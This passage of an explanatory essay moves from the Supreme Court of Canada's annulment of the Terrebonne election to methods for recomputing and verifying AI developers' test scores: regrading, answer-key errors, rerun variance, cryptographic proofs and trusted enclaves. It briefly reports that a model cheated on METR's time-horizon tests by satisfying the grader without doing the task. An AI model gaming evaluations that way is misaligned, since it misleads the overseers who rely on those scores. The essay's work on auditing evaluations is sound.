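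Sinclair-Desgagné appealed within the eight days. The Supreme Court heard the case on February 13, 2026, and the judges questioned Auguste's lawyer closely. CKOM reported that Chief Justice Richard Wagner interrupted the lawyer when he argued that Bossé "was not prevented from voting". The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case information* records the oral judgment given that same day, when the Chief Justice announced that a majority would allow the appeal and that the Court annulled the election. The contest ended 291 days after the vote, compared with 12 days for the recount, and Auguste held the seat in the meantime. According to CKOM, Sinclair-Desgagné said afterwards that until that day the district's member had lacked the legitimacy to represent it.

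### Whether an honest mistake is an irregularity

The Supreme Court of Canada published its reasons on September 18, 2026. According to the Court's summary of the case, Justice Mahmud Jamal wrote for six judges, including the Chief Justice and Justice Michelle O'Bonsawin. Justices Andromache Karakatsanis and Sheilah Martin wrote a joint dissent, which Justice Mary Moreau joined. The majority found that the Superior Court had made a legal error at every stage of the *Opitz* test.

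The first of those errors was about intent. Section 524(1)(b) lists irregularities separately from fraud and from corrupt or illegal practices. The majority reasoned that the word would add little to the list if an irregularity also needed a dishonest motive, and courts presume that Parliament does not use redundant words. An honest mistake can keep someone from voting just as fraud can. The majority pointed out that *Opitz* had treated the wrongly signed certificates at polling station 89 as irregularities, although nobody suspected bad faith.

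Under the new ruling, a serious administrative error can be an irregularity even if it was honest and unintentional, as long as it could undermine a voter's franchise. The error need not breach any provision of the Act. The majority needed this broader definition because the Chief Electoral Officer sets most of the procedures for voting by mail, and they found no specific provision that the official had broken. The definition goes beyond the wording of *Opitz*, which defined an irregularity as a breach of a statutory provision designed to establish entitlement to vote. That wording suited the dispute in *Opitz*, which was over whether the wrong people had voted. In Terrebonne, nobody doubted that Bossé was entitled to vote, and the complaint was that her ballot never arrived.

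Even so, both rulings put the voter's right ahead of the procedure. The majority in *Opitz* upheld the Etobicoke Centre election because it would not let clerical errors cancel the votes of people who were entitled to vote. The majority in 2026 annulled the Terrebonne election because a clerical error had kept out the vote of a person who was entitled to vote.

The error was serious largely because Elections Canada failed to correct it. The agency had caused it, knew about it for three weeks through its own employee, and could have fixed it with a phone call or a new envelope. The majority noted that the agency would have expected an employee to contact the affected voters. The majority also reasoned that annulling the result would strengthen public trust by confirming that "a federal election should not be decided by known and correctable official errors", as quoted by The Canadian Press.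 Because the argument relies so heavily on these facts, a later court could well treat a mistake that nobody discovered in time as less serious.

### The voter's own responsibility

Auguste's best argument came from sections 239(2) and 240 of the Act, under which a person who votes by special ballot "shall ensure" that it arrives before the polls close and has the "sole responsibility" for its arriving in time. Bossé had a tracking number but did not use it. If she had, she might have found out that her ballot was missing and voted in person.

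The three dissenting judges accepted this. They observed that nothing in those sections limits the voter's responsibility to cases where Elections Canada has made no mistakes. In their view, mistakes are bound to happen when thousands of temporary workers run an election, and Parliament assigned that risk in mail voting to the people who choose to vote that way. They described the mistake as "limited in scope, inadvertent in origin, and confined in its operation", and would have ended the case at the first stage by finding no irregularity.

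The majority answered that courts should not read a provision so broadly that it goes beyond its purpose. In its view, sections 239(2) and 240 make the voter bear the risks that Elections Canada cannot control, such as slow mail or a ballot posted too late, but do not excuse the agency's own errors, least of all those it knew about. Lee describes how the majority also tested the opposite reading against worse cases. If the voter were solely responsible, no failure in the mail-voting system could count as an irregularity as long as the voter might in theory have voted another way, even if an official had deliberately tampered with ballots in transit.

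The dissent's reading of "sole responsibility" is more natural, but the majority's example of tampering is hard to answer on that reading. It is also hard to see why a voter who used the agency's own envelope, three weeks early, should have suspected that its address was wrong.

### Why the court would not look at the ballot

The applicant also had to show that the irregularity affected the result. The Superior Court had reasoned that counting Bossé's ballot, which was in evidence and confirmed her account, would have given Sinclair-Desgagné one more vote and produced a tie.

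The majority called that reasoning an error, although it helped the side that eventually won. At every stage of the case, the secrecy of the ballot rules out any inquiry into how a person voted, so a court may ask only whether an official error kept a ballot from being counted. The majority found it sufficient that Bossé's ballot had not been counted.

If Bossé had voted for Auguste, counting her ballot would have raised the margin from one to two, yet the court would still have annulled the election on the same reasoning. A court that refuses to look at the ballot cannot know whom she voted for. As with the magic number in *Opitz*, it has to assume that the affected vote might have gone whichever way would most damage the result.

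A rule that ignores how a missing voter had voted will occasionally cause an election to be repeated unnecessarily, but there are reasons to accept that. If a court's decision depended on the content of the ballot, the parties would have a strong incentive to find it out and to put pressure on the few people whose ballots mattered. Those voters would in effect be choosing the winner in public, months after everyone else had voted in secret.

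### From "may annul" to "must"

One vote was affected and the margin was one, so the magic number test was met. The remaining question was whether the court could still decline to annul the election. According to Lee, the majority held that when the affected votes equal or exceed the margin, the result is in doubt and it would be unreasonable not to annul. The word "may" in section 531(2) therefore leaves a judge very little room to refuse once the applicant has proved enough affected votes. The Superior Court judge accepted the numbers but thought the mistake forgivable, and a judge can no longer uphold an election on that basis.

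The dissenting judges thought this would make every election result less stable and less final. If a mistake affecting one vote could undo a result, they could hardly imagine an official error too small to do so, The Canadian Press reported. Jamal acknowledged that annulment is a grave step because it cancels the votes of everyone in the district. But he described the kind of irregularity in the case as "narrowly circumscribed" and expected annulments to remain extremely rare because the *Opitz* test is so stringent.

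The history so far favors Jamal. Global News reported that no court had overturned a federal election result since 1988, leaving aside the Ontario ruling in *Opitz*, which the Supreme Court reversed. Small mistakes can also annul only very close results, and there are few of those. A lapse that lost 500 mailed ballots could not annul an election won by 5,000 votes, however badly the officials had behaved.

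The dissent's warning is stronger for those few districts. Nearly every election includes some honest clerical mistakes, and after a four-vote result like Windsor's, a losing candidate now has good reason to look for four voters whose ballots went astray through an official's fault. Whether courts see many such cases will depend on how strictly they apply the requirement that the error be serious. Arthur Hamilton, a Toronto litigator, told Canadian Lawyer that the division came from "competing instincts about what most people feel about courts undoing elections", and that which side is more persuasive depends largely on the reader.

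Elections Canada can reduce the risk by making fewer mistakes and correcting them sooner. In a statement on the day of the judgment, Elections Canada (2026) said it had reviewed its special-ballot process after the general election and had already acted on the recommendations. It did not say what else it would change in response to the ruling.

### Three ballots the court could not reopen

The parties had contested three ballots before the recount judge in Terrebonne, and the Superior Court gave the uncertain status of those ballots as one reason for refusing to annul the election. This reason had some force because the race was decided by one vote. If the recount judge had ruled wrongly on even one of the three, the true margin might have been two votes, too many for a single missing envelope to erase. The race might also have been tied, or the other candidate might have won.

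The majority held that the three ballots were irrelevant. Whether a judge should have accepted or rejected a ballot is a ground for a recount, so section 524(2) does not allow it as a ground for contesting the election. The certified result of the recount was conclusive, so the court had to accept the margin of one vote.

The law therefore treated doubtful ballots differently depending on whether they had reached the recount judge. The judge had ruled on three ballots, and no later court could revisit those rulings, even though any of them might have decided the seat. Another ballot had never reached the judge, and it was enough to annul the election. The annulment did not contradict the recount. The judge had correctly certified that Auguste received more of the votes in the boxes, and the Supreme Court did not dispute that.

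The contest still depends on the recount, however, because the magic number test compares the number of affected votes with the margin from the recount. An undetected error in the recount carries over to the contest, where the rule against recount grounds prevents anyone from correcting it. The narrower the margin, the more the contest depends on its accuracy. An assessor who reviews how an AI developer ran a test may likewise have to rely on someone else's recomputed score.

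### The second vote

Terrebonne held its by-election on April 13, 2026, five months before the Supreme Court gave its reasons for annulling the original election. Auguste won again, this time by 731 votes, according to La Presse Canadienne's *La Cour suprême explique pourquoi elle a annulé l'élection dans Terrebonne* (2026). CBA National Magazine noted that her win secured a majority in the House of Commons for Prime Minister Mark Carney, so the seat mattered more than it had a year earlier.

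The by-election measured what the people of Terrebonne wanted in April 2026, and it cannot settle who would have won in 2025 if every mailed ballot had arrived. CFJC Today's *Liberals win Terrebonne rematch after previous one-vote victory overturned* (2026) gives Auguste 48.4 percent of the vote and Sinclair-Desgagné 46.8. In 2025 each had received about 38.7 percent. Their combined share rose from roughly 77 percent to 95, which suggests that many supporters of the other parties moved to one of the two leading candidates or stayed home once they knew how close the race was.

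## Recomputing a reported test score

A Canadian recount judge may add up the statements of the vote, count the valid ballots, or open every envelope. An assessor recomputing an AI developer's score can similarly add up the table of grades again, regrade the transcripts behind those grades, or go on to examine the attempts that the developer excluded or failed because of their format. None of these checks involves testing the model again, but the more thorough ones can move the score across a threshold.

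In an invented example, a developer tests its model on 200 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a protected computer, and has promised extra safeguards if the model solves at least half of them. It reports that the model solved 92, or 46%. The threshold is 100 tasks, so the margin is 8. In 18 of the 200 attempts, the grading program could not read an answer, and the developer's rule is to count those as failures. The other 182 were 92 passes and 90 failures.

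### Adding up the grades again

To recompute a score, the assessor needs only the table of grades, with a line for each task, and a list of the tasks the developer set out to use. Recomputing catches addition errors, tasks entered twice, missing lines, and percentages worked out from the wrong total. It takes very little judgment and reveals very little, which matters when the tasks describe how to do something dangerous. A developer that would not share even the table could perhaps offer a cryptographic proof that it did the sum correctly. In the example, the assessor counts 92 passes on 200 lines, which matches the reported score.

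Re-adding the scores only works if the table stays the same. When OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, some of the comparison scores in the announcement changed within hours. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and reported that a score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. OpenAI had told the magazine that adjustments before publication are normal when asked about an earlier change to a draft, but these changes came after publication. An assessor who confirmed the first figure would have checked a number that was no longer on the page by that evening. A developer that wants an outsider to check its arithmetic therefore has to provide a dated copy of the table that won't change.

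### Regrading the attempts that counted

To regrade, the assessor needs the transcripts, the answer key or grading instructions, and the version of the grading program that the developer used. Regrading finds correct answers marked wrong, wrong answers marked correct, and mistakes in the key itself. The assessor has to judge what counts as solving the task.

In the example, the assessor regrades all 182 readable attempts and finds three successes marked as failures. In each, the model got into the computer by a route that the task's author had not thought of, and the grading program checked only for the expected one. All 92 passes were graded correctly, so the total rises to 95, still five short of the threshold.

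The work needed to recompute a score depends on the kind of answer. Answers to FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, are relatively easy to grade. The model submits a few lines of code that return its answer, often a whole number, and a program compares that with the key. Proofs are much harder to grade. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty expert reviewers meet for two days in October to grade the anonymized work of five AI systems on ten problems. It then published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referee reports and the system logs, so any mathematician who doubts a grade can look at what the reviewers saw. A developer could hardly publish the same records for a test about building weapons, so an assessor would have to read them in private.

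### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Specialists contributed each problem and its solution, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right.

Astra's score was lower at first because the initial grading marked it wrong on several more problems. When the researchers went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the expert's corrected solution. Even a careful regrade against the original key would have repeated these errors.

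The researchers also made a change to the key that is less clearly a correction. After the final runs, they noticed that two prompts did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They widened the key to allow the choices the agents had made. That seems fair to the agents, but a stricter grader might have rejected some of those answers, much as Justice Handrigan in Newfoundland rejected ballots marked outside the circle.

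An error in a test's grader is easier to correct than an error in a question, because the score can be recomputed from stored answers without rerunning the models. Epoch AI found one error of each kind in January 2026 in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and describes the corrections in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For the problem with the faulty grader, Epoch regraded the solutions that models had already given, and five model versions gained a point. The other problem was misstated, so regrading the stored answers could not show how the models would have done on the intended question. Epoch had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, and two solved it.

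Epoch AI found many more errors in FrontierMath after both repairs. It had previously known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and had assumed 10% as a conservative figure. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, it had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board, but model rankings stayed similar.

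Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems. A developer's in-house test of dangerous tasks may well have had less scrutiny. In the invented example, the margin of 8 tasks is only 4% of the test. If even 10% of the answer key were wrong, that would be 20 entries, enough to change the result if most of them caused successes to be scored as failures.

Chandra and colleagues describe going back to answers marked wrong. A check limited to those answers can only raise a score, because it misses wrong answers that were marked right. That did little harm in their case, since a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident when the answer is a long decimal. False passes are a greater danger when a model can satisfy the grading program without doing the task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it cheated in METR's time-horizon tests.

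A developer's incentive to look for grading errors also depends on the test. On a mathematics benchmark, the developer wants a high score, so it has reason to object when a correct answer is marked wrong. On a test of dangerous abilities, a high score brings extra safeguards and perhaps a delayed release, so nobody at the developer gains by searching the failures for missed successes. In a Canadian recount, each candidate can have a representative present to object to a ballot. When a developer grades its own model, there is no opponent to object, so the assessor has to check passes and failures with equal care.

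### Going through the attempts that did not count

The most thorough recomputation needs a record of every attempt, including those that crashed or ran out of time, a log of what went wrong, and the developer's rule for excluding attempts. With these, an assessor can find correct answers that the grading program could not read, attempts that failed because of a lost connection, and attempts that staff excluded against their own rule. This recomputation also takes the most judgment, because the assessor has to decide how to treat missing answers and answers in the wrong form.

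In the example, the assessor reads the 18 unreadable attempts. In five of them, the model had found the password but put it in the middle of a sentence, when the program expected the password alone. Nine contain wrong answers, and four are blank because the connection failed.

| Stage | Successes found | Total solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | – | 92 | 46% |
| Re-adding the grades | 0 | 92 | 46% |
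| Regrading readable attempts | 3 | 95 | 47.5% |
| Re-examining unreadable attempts | 5 | 100 | 50% |

The model has now reached the threshold, on the same 200 attempts that the developer used to show that it had not.

Whether the five should count is open to argument. Under FrontierMath's rules, a model that does not submit an answer scores zero on that problem. A strict rule makes sense in a contest between models, where following instructions may be part of the skill, but it makes less sense in a test of danger, since an intruder could still use a password that appeared in a sentence. If the developer had published the strict rule before the test, though, an assessor who counted the five would be changing the rule, not correcting a mistake. An honest assessor would report both totals, 95 under the published rule and 100 under the lenient one.

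The rule for missing answers can matter even more than the grades. If the developer had dropped the 18 unreadable attempts instead of counting them as failures, its score would have been 92 out of 182, or 50.5%, and the model would have crossed the threshold before any corrections.

Such differences occur in real tests and can be much larger. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports how the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks tested OpenAI's model o3. At the medium setting, o3 returned 93 of 100 answers on the older puzzles. ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong, which gave a score of 53%. At the high setting, o3 returned only 37 answers. The score would have been 82% if ARC Prize had ignored the 63 missing answers and about 30% if it had counted them as wrong. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard instead. It had noticed that the answers that came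 back first were more often right, so the 37 answers were probably to the easier puzzles.

Stored records also cannot show how a model would have done on an attempt that came back blank. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, 8 of the 48 attempts hit network errors or timeouts. Epoch had them graded as they stood, which generally meant a fail. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. The errors probably lowered its score only a little, since it solved so few of the other 40, but regrading could not prove that.

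An assessor short of time need not start with all 200 transcripts. As in a risk-limiting audit, a random sample can be enough if it turns up no errors. In the example the developer graded 108 attempts as failures, and the result is wrong only if at least 8 of them were successes. If there were that many, a random 33 of the 108 would include at least one of them with a probability of 95%. An assessor who read 33 and found no missed success could reasonably stop there. One who found any would have to read on, perhaps through all 108. (This sample tests only for missed successes, which are the errors that could make a claim of safety false.)

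### Why a rerun is a different check

The recomputed total of 100 describes 200 stored attempts. A rerun produces 200 new attempts, and the results can differ even under identical settings. A language model usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so it may solve a task in one run and fail it in another.

Statisticians measure this variation with the standard error, roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the model's true rate of success. For 200 independent tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, it is

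√(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. That is 7 tasks, and the margin is 8. Even if the model's true rate were exactly 46%, a faithful rerun with the same model, tasks and settings would reach 100 about one time in seven. If the true rate were 50%, as the recomputed score suggests, a rerun would fall short of 100 about 47% of the time, which is nearly a coin toss.

Rerunning a test cannot confirm or refute a count made from stored transcripts. If the assessor counts 100 successes in the transcripts and the developer then reruns the test and gets 96, both totals can be right. The developer might prefer to publish the 96, and recomputing that total would not reveal that an earlier run had reached the threshold.

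The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, which exaggerates the variation between reruns on the same tasks if some are harder than others. Suppose the model always solves 80 of the tasks, never solves 96, and has an even chance of solving each of the other 24. It still averages 92, but to reach 100 it would have to solve at least 20 of those 24, which would happen less than once in a thousand reruns. The full 3.5 points apply if the developer draws new tasks of the same kind each time, or if the tasks are all equally uncertain.

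Actual models seem to be somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the same 48 problems. It solved six each time, but eight in the two runs combined, so only four problems were in both sets. Had all 48 been equally hard, the runs would have shared about one. Some problems were clearly more within its reach than others, yet the grade on four of the 48 changed between runs while the score stayed the same. (Part of the change may come from the software, since one run used the ChatGPT website and the other used Epoch's usual setup.)

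Linked tasks have the opposite effect, making a score less stable than the formula suggests. In the physics test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web access and 21 with it. Chandra and colleagues traced the difference largely to a set of linked problems in which the model made a sign error early and carried it through the rest. Those problems were not independent, since one error lost the model several grades. The researchers ran each agent only once under each condition, to save time and money, and warned readers to allow for the resulting uncertainty.

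Grading can also introduce chance. Many answers are too varied for a simple program to check, so developers often have another AI model grade them. Changing the grading model can change the scores and even the ranking of the models tested. If the grading model samples its text at random, an assessor who regrades the same transcripts with the same model and instructions may get a slightly different total. The developer can limit this problem by storing the grading model's version, its instructions and its replies for the assessor to read and judge.

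Chandra and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting their questions. Answers in physics are often formulas, which can be written in many equivalent forms. The team considered using a model to decide whether two formulas matched, but thought this would introduce new errors. Instead, they put numerical values into each question so that the answer became a number or a list of numbers. A program can compare these directly, though few dangerous tasks can be rewritten this way.

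A rerun also depends on the software around the model, as GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled score on ARC-AGI-3 showed. EconoTimes (2026) reported that when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software but 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. Someone repeating the test with the wrong setup might accuse an honest developer of making up the 37-point difference. The limit on tokens, the short pieces in which a model reads and writes text, can matter too. In November 2025 Epoch saw that models were increasingly reaching this limit on FrontierMath, so it raised the limit tenfold, gave the benchmark a new version number and retested a selection of recent models.

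### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI faced a similar accusation after it announced o3 in December 2024. It reported that the model had solved a little over 25% of FrontierMath, when rival models were solving less than 2%. On April 18, 2025, two days after o3's release, Epoch published its own result of about 10%.

| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
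| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 |
| Problems in the set | Apparently 180 | 290 |
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |

Luck cannot explain the difference. On sets of that size the standard errors are about 3 and 2 points, and the gap is 15.

Epoch, which had no part in OpenAI's test, suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, allowed the model more computing time, or run a different set of problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, pointed out that the model had also changed. ARC Prize had tested a preview of o3 that same December, and OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and did not have the preview's level of computing. Any of these differences could lower a score, and Epoch did not say how much each contributed.

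The lower figure did not correct the higher one, though many readers thought it did. Checking whether OpenAI had counted properly in December would have required regrading its December transcripts. Epoch's test was closer to a rerun, and an inexact one because so much had changed. Both figures may be accurate. The better criticism of the 25% is that it described a model and an amount of computing that customers never got. A recount of the December answers would not have revealed that.

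The funding of the test had already caused a dispute in January. Epoch had needed permission from OpenAI to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch would hold back. Epoch was still finalizing that set, so the December score came with no comparison between problems whose solutions OpenAI had and those whose solutions it lacked.

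Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, as saying that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and demanded to know whether OpenAI had trained on the problems directly or indirectly. If it had, an assessor regrading the model's answers would still have marked them correct.

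The problems that Epoch holds back offer a partial test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a later model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 52% of the easier-tier problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, where Epoch holds back the problems as well, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI's later models, but they are not evidence about o3. Even for the later models, a modest advantage could easily go unnoticed, because the easier tiers have only 53 held-back solutions, which puts a standard error of about 7 points on the 42%.

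Both o3 figures also come from the original version of FrontierMath, which had errors in 42% of its problems. Scores on the corrected version are now far higher. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4, and in September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, so a score of 98% leaves about one unsolved, which a single remaining error in the answer key could explain.

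## Proving a score without opening the records

Recomputing a score requires access to at least some of the developer's records, which the developer may reasonably refuse. Some records are dangerous, and anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. The owner of a private test worries that the developer could train its next model on the questions.

Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware let an outsider confirm a score while some or all of this material stays secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical argument that anyone can check without learning the secret data it relies on. Trusted hardware is a chip that signs a record of what it ran.

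### Fingerprints and zero-knowledge proofs

Both methods start with a hash, or fingerprint, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight in a model's file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a model without revealing it by publishing the hash of its weights.

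*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to attach a proof to a test score. The developer converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of simple operations such as additions, multiplications and table lookups. The developer then runs the test as usual and produces, for each task, a proof that a model with the published fingerprint turns the task's input into the recorded output. Anyone can verify the proofs with a small public file, without the weights.

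Verifying a proof is much quicker than repeating the calculation. Many recent systems encode the numbers in each step as a polynomial and test claims about it at random points. If a claim is false, the developer's polynomial differs from the correct one. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so a verifier who picks one of N points at random misses the error with a probability of at most d/N. The system that Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable* picks from about 2¹²⁴ points, and Solberg calculates a chance of about 1 in 2¹⁰³ that the verifier accepts a false proof. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the developer must also mask the values it reveals so that they give away nothing about the weights.

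The developer still has to turn many proofs into one score. It can publish them as a bundle and let readers add up the results, but that exposes every answer. South and colleagues also describe a further proof that the results were added correctly, so that only the score becomes public. Such a proof is fairly easy when grading means comparing an answer with a key, but much harder for a programming test, where it also has to cover running the code the model wrote.

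A zero-knowledge proof hides the model from the assessor, but the developer still sees the assessor's tasks because the developer has to run the model on them.

### What a proof costs

The largest language model that South and colleagues tested, nanoGPT, had only 250,000 weights, and proving a single token took 46 minutes. *DiFR*, a 2025 paper on checking model outputs, reports that a 2024 system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days.

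Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, are far faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

| System | Weights in the model | Proving time | Hides the weights |
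|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes for one pass | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion of them active for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | Yes |

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg puts it at 41 to 50 times as long for Sable, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems with reported slowdowns of about 10 to 1,000 times.

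The monetary cost can be quite low. Solberg estimates 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. If each attempt in the invented test of 200 dangerous tasks fit within that length, proving all of them would cost about $13 and take one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) about five hours. A test in which a model works for hours with tools would cost far more, and the longest sequence Solberg reports is 16,384 tokens. The proof would also cover only the model's side of the work. It would treat whatever a tool or a target computer sends back as an input, without showing that the input was genuine.

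Neither system is fully suited to a safety test of a secret model. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that they would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, or 100 runs of a 200-task test. He intends them for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token, the model's top choice after a given text. That is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. For longer answers, FlashProve can optionally check every token against a looser standard, but this check still accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

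Developers can save most of the computing time of a full proof by proving only part of the calculation, much as a risk-limiting audit checks only a sample of ballots. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer fingerprints every intermediate value and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the fingerprinting took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. But the developer has to disclose the weights along the path, and the check can miss an error elsewhere in the network. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes sampled proofs, layer by layer, for a model with 70 billion weights, but reports only a single run.

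### Rounding and exact checks

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, each small number is rounded away and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A GPU does many additions at once, and their order can depend on the software and on how many other requests it is handling.

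These differences usually change nothing. But *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can make the model choose the other word, and the rest of the text may then diverge. An assessor who repeats an honest developer's run on another machine could get a different answer, and perhaps a different grade. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that checks results by running the model again and comparing outputs. Even one stray bit would make honest and dishonest operators hard to tell apart, so the service's designers force every run to match exactly.

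Forcing a match normally slows a model down. *LLM-42* (2026) limits the slowdown by forcing a match only for work that needs it, such as evaluation and auditing. The software generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation, and redoes any part that does not match.

Sable and FlashProve avoid rounding differences by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result whatever the order of operations. The conversion slightly changes the model. Solberg found that Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Test scores change less than token choices. On two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests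 of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a 200-task test, 1.7 points is about three tasks, which would not overturn a lead of eight but could easily decide a closer result.

Another approach is to accept small differences. TOPLOC, an earlier method that Solberg describes, stores a compact summary of the model's intermediate values. A verifier then reruns the model and checks whether the new values are close enough. This works with ordinary software and adds little overhead, but the verifier needs the model's weights, and a tolerance wide enough for normal rounding differences may also let through a slightly altered model.

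### Sealed processors

With trusted hardware, outsiders can check a run without comparing it to a second one. The chip sets up an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The chip also holds a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement listing the fingerprints of the software inside the enclave. Outsiders can use the manufacturer's certificates to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

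Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a test procedure that runs in an enclave. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, creates a fresh encryption key and signs an attestation for it. After the developer and the assessor have each checked the attestation, the developer uploads the encrypted model, and the assessor uploads the encrypted tasks and grading program. Neither side sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, tasks and grading program. This statement goes into a public log. The grading program can be any ordinary program, so the procedure avoids the difficulty of proving that code ran correctly.

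The prototype ran a compressed model with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow, mainly because the enclave had no GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the processor without the enclave, while the ratio with the enclave is 48. Compression also lowered the model's score on a knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%.

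GPUs with built-in enclaves have since removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They measured a slowdown of about 1 to 3% with well-configured software and 30 to 40% with standard configurations. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection works.

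Google and several partners have tried the method on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that they tested it on private safety prompts from MLCommons, a benchmarking organization. No model had processed these prompts before. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud, and staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, graded the answers. A 2024 pilot by some of the same people used the much older GPT-2 and five rows of test data. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

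The pilot also required the owners of the prompts to rely heavily on Google, the company whose model they were testing. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking an enclave would take collusion between the cloud operator and the chip maker. In the pilot, Google had developed the model, operated the cloud, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. Its software for running the model included parts that the other side could not inspect, which AVERI knew and accepted. Using a different cloud operator would reduce the reliance on Google, but Google would then have to send its weights to someone else's machines.

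Physical access is another weakness. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that chip makers have kept the overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks. An assessor therefore has to check the building's security as well as the attestation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its main memory unencrypted, which its successor, the B100, corrects. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from several makers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. That makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also gives a thief more chances, since breaking one enclave is enough to leak the model and the tasks.

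### What a valid proof establishes

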